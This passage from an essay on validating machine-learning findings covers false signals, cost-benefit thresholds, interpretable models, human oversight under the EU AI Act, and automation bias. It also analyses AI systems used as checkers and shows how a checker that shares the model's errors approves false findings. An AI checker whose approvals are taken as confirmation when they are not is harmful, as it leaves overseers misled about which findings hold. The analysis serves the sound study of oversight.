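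In the second case, the false signal is present in all the data available for testing. If staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network that relies on position and a network that relies on signs of disease would make identical predictions for every patient, so no amount of ordinary data could distinguish them. A sick patient in the position used for healthy ones would show which signal a network uses, but the data include no such patient. Researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require knowledge that the model can't supply.

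The third case is a model that is right about every possible input. Another model could give the same answers by different internal steps, as with the two ways of computing XOR. Faithful explanations of the two models would then describe different mechanisms, and at most one of these could match the mechanism in the world.

Building known causes into the model doesn't avoid the problem, according to Oh and Jin. An explanation of such a model may describe real causes, but only because people put them in the model.

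Their argument is sound as a claim about proof, but it does less to undermine the idea that good predictions are evidence. Each new hospital where a model succeeds rules out some false signals and makes the remaining explanations more probable, although it can't distinguish between two explanations that make identical predictions. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough when the goal is prediction. They also accept explanations as a source of candidate hypotheses, provided that outside knowledge or tests support them, but they leave open what counts as good support.

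Oh was more optimistic in an earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), arguing that approximate explanations can provide real scientific understanding if people state their limits and test them against data, much as physicists learn from simplified models. One of the paper's starting assumptions, that properly validated explanations can yield testable insights, is close to the claim it defends. Still, both papers call for people to test what an explanation suggests on the phenomenon itself.

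An explanation can also change how much people think they know. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools, which appeal to scientists by promising greater productivity and objectivity, can lead them to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Their article offers a framework for the risk and doesn't measure how often it occurs. In the wavy-line experiment, however, some people given poor heat maps wrongly thought they understood the classifier. A rule that people must understand a model before accepting its conclusions would therefore need a test of understanding that doesn't rely on their own impression.

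### Testing a hypothesis and applying a conclusion

How much evidence a conclusion needs depends on what people do with it next. Suppose p is the probability that it is true, B is the benefit if it is, C is the cost of testing it, and H is the harm of acting on it if it is false. As a rough guide, and assuming that the test is accurate,

test it if p·B > C

apply it without a test if p·B > (1 − p)·H

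If a true hypothesis brings a benefit of 20 and testing it costs 1, it is worth testing when it has more than a 5% chance of being true. If acting on a false conclusion does harm of 180, the probability has to be above 90% before anyone should act. The same model could easily be good enough to choose hypotheses for testing but far from good enough to justify acting on its conclusions.

Sullivan's third network, the deep patient model, is a medical example of the first kind. It learned from large numbers of medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models. But it had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that the tests did not help the model tell who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that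 the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She suggests treating its patterns as hypotheses for statistical studies, clinical trials or studies that follow people for years. If a pattern turns out to be false, researchers have lost time and money, but no doctor has changed a patient's treatment because of it.

The melanoma network is an example of the second kind when a doctor uses it to decide whether to remove a mole. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 moles, 50 of them melanomas, and the network flags 140, including 45 of the melanomas. (These figures are invented.) The clinic sends the flagged moles to a laboratory and soon learns that 32% are cancerous. The five patients with missed melanomas go home. They may return a year later or go to another hospital, and the clinic may never connect their illness with the network's mistake.

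The clinic can't tell from its own records that the network caught 90% of the melanomas. It could remove a random tenth of the 860 unflagged moles to look for missed cancers, but that would mean 86 operations, most of them unnecessary, and about 59% of the time the sample would contain none of the five missed melanomas. Following all the patients for several years would work better, but other patients would depend on the network in the meantime. The network's record also doesn't cover everyone. Sullivan notes that its training images came mainly from white skin and that it is unreliable on other skin tones.

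Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim. Sullivan argues in a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that higher inductive risk calls for both stronger outside validation and more transparency. The melanoma example supports the call for transparency too, since a doctor who can't observe a model's mistakes has more reason to want to see how it works.

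Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and argues for using models that people can read directly. She argues that these models are not usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or test results. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules did about as well on data from one Florida county. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

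A short model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

An explanation of a model can be true without being complete. "The asthma term lowers the score" is true of the 2015 pneumonia model, though nobody could replace the model with that statement. Rudin's best-known argument therefore goes too far in claiming that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong because one that matched the model perfectly would make it unnecessary. But Rudin is right that people can't rely on a separate explanatory model that disagrees with the original in a tenth of cases if they don't know which tenth.

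Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This seems useful even where readable models are less accurate, as they may be with images, because it would show buyers how much accuracy they gain by giving up readability. Neither requirement would have been enough to protect the pneumonia patients, because a readable model also contained the asthma rule, and someone still had to know how hospitals treated asthma.

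Rudin and Duede disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin accepts opaque models as a step in discovering knowledge, for example to find out how accurate a prediction can be, and Duede agrees that opacity is a serious concern in high-stakes decisions.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, exempting AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and imposing duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many that affect individuals directly. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

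Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a system must supply it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
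- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A melanoma classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

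The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is based on the assumption that awareness helps, but in the dog-breed experiment, a warning about false signals helped only people who saw one particular kind of explanation. Heat maps are meant to help people interpret output, but clinicians who saw them still did worse with a biased model than with no model. These participants had little or no training with the systems they judged, so trained overseers might do better. But a provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a warning and a heat map, even though neither worked reliably in these experiments.

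The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act concentrates on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and sets a duty of awareness that will be hard to enforce. An overseer with a minute per case may accept too much output even if the provider has described the danger well.

Measuring whether overseers reject wrong outputs would be more informative than asking whether they are aware of a bias. An organisation could mix cases with known errors into a training exercise and count how many its staff catch. Catching 14 errors out of 14 would be reasonable evidence that an overseer's true detection rate is above 80%, because someone with a rate of exactly 80% would do this only about 4% of the time. The exercise would also need cases in which the system is right, or an overseer could pass by rejecting everything.

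### Can AI systems do part of the checking?

Laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, and AI systems could examine many of them with little human effort. An AI checker could rerun code, search for earlier publications, or look for patients who appear in both the training and the test data. People could then focus on the findings that remain.

How much this helps depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that produced the finding. Let f be the share of false findings that the checker would pass if its errors were unrelated to the finder's. Let c be the share of false findings that contain an error the checker shares and therefore never catches. Then

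share of false findings that pass = c + (1 − c)·f

Suppose a model produces 100 findings, of which 20 are true, and a checker passes 90% of the true ones. If the checker shares none of the model's errors and passes 10% of the false findings, 18 true and 8 false findings pass, so 69% of those that pass are true. If the checker instead shares the error behind half of the false findings, it passes all 40 of those and 4 of the other 40, so only 29% of the findings that pass are true. The checker still rejects 38 findings, but treating its approval as confirmation would usually be a mistake.

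In their account of robustness analysis, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represents individual people and their contacts, and the other divides the population into cells on a map. Agreement between such different models is some evidence that a result doesn't come from a quirk of either. Changing only a model's settings or starting conditions wouldn't provide the variety that robustness analysis needs.

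For learned models, differences in data probably matter more than differences in design. The two single-cell models differed in design but were trained on the same kind of data, and their agreement did little to predict experimental results. Two language models trained on the same literature may likewise share its errors. Messeri and Crockett warn that AI tools could produce scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives and science becomes more vulnerable to error. Using similar models to both propose and approve findings could easily create one.

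Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is limited, and little of it measures shared errors directly. The language model that checked protein features for Jedryszek and Crook mostly compared amino acids. GPT-6 Astra replaced Bastounis and colleagues' faulty argument with a correct one when it translated the proof into Lean. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, AI-assisted teams had no advantage over teams without AI. These results come from different tasks, so they can't be combined into one error rate for AI checkers.

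Lean is a much stronger checker than a language model because it doesn't learn from the same texts as the model that wrote the proof, but it can check few findings about the world.

Researchers could measure c by testing AI checkers on a model's predictions without showing them the experimental results. For example, a laboratory could withhold the results of new gene-silencing experiments, ask a checker to judge which predictions are correct, and count how many of the wrong ones it approves. Without such a test, the checker's reliability would also be unknown.

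Until then, an AI checker's objections are probably more useful than its approvals. If it reports that 12 patients appear in both the training and the test data, a person can look up those patients in a few minutes, but a report of no problems gives the person nothing specific to look up.

### What a reviewer needs in order to reject a finding

A reviewer first needs to know where the data came from, as the COVID-19 detectors showed. For a blood test, the reviewer would want to know who collected the samples, how long each one stood before processing, and whether the same staff handled patients and controls. The reviewer should also have a record of the patterns that the researchers or their AI system tried and dropped.

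The reviewer also needs data that nobody used to find the pattern. Such data become less reliable as a check with repeated use. If a team tests 20 false findings on the same reserved patients with a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will pass is about 64% if the tests are independent. Someone outside the team should therefore hold the data and record every test. These safeguards aren't enough when a false signal is present in all available data, as in Oh and Jin's example of patient positioning, so the reviewer also has to be able to ask for an experiment.

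Careful review takes time. A reviewer with 20 hours a week and 100 findings to examine has 12 minutes for each, so spending four hours on one suspicious finding uses up the time for 20. An organisation that counts only completed reviews will therefore reward careless reviewers over careful ones, who fall behind. It could instead have reviewers examine a random sample thoroughly and leave the other findings unapproved.

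Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to stop a finding from being used. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Formal authority may not be enough if the reviewer works for someone who profits from the finding. Rudin points out that companies can earn money from an opaque model without being responsible for the quality of individual predictions, while a prisoner may serve a longer sentence because of a typing error.

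Oversight also depends on what happens to a finding when the reviewer can't decide. If the organisation uses it anyway, the reviewer can stop it only by proving it false, which may be impossible with the data available. Waiting to act on a hypothesis usually does little harm beyond the delay, but refusing to approve a melanoma classifier could also harm patients if doctors would miss more cancers without it. The reviewer should therefore compare the classifier with the care patients would otherwise receive, for example through a trial that randomly assigns clinics to use it or continue as before.
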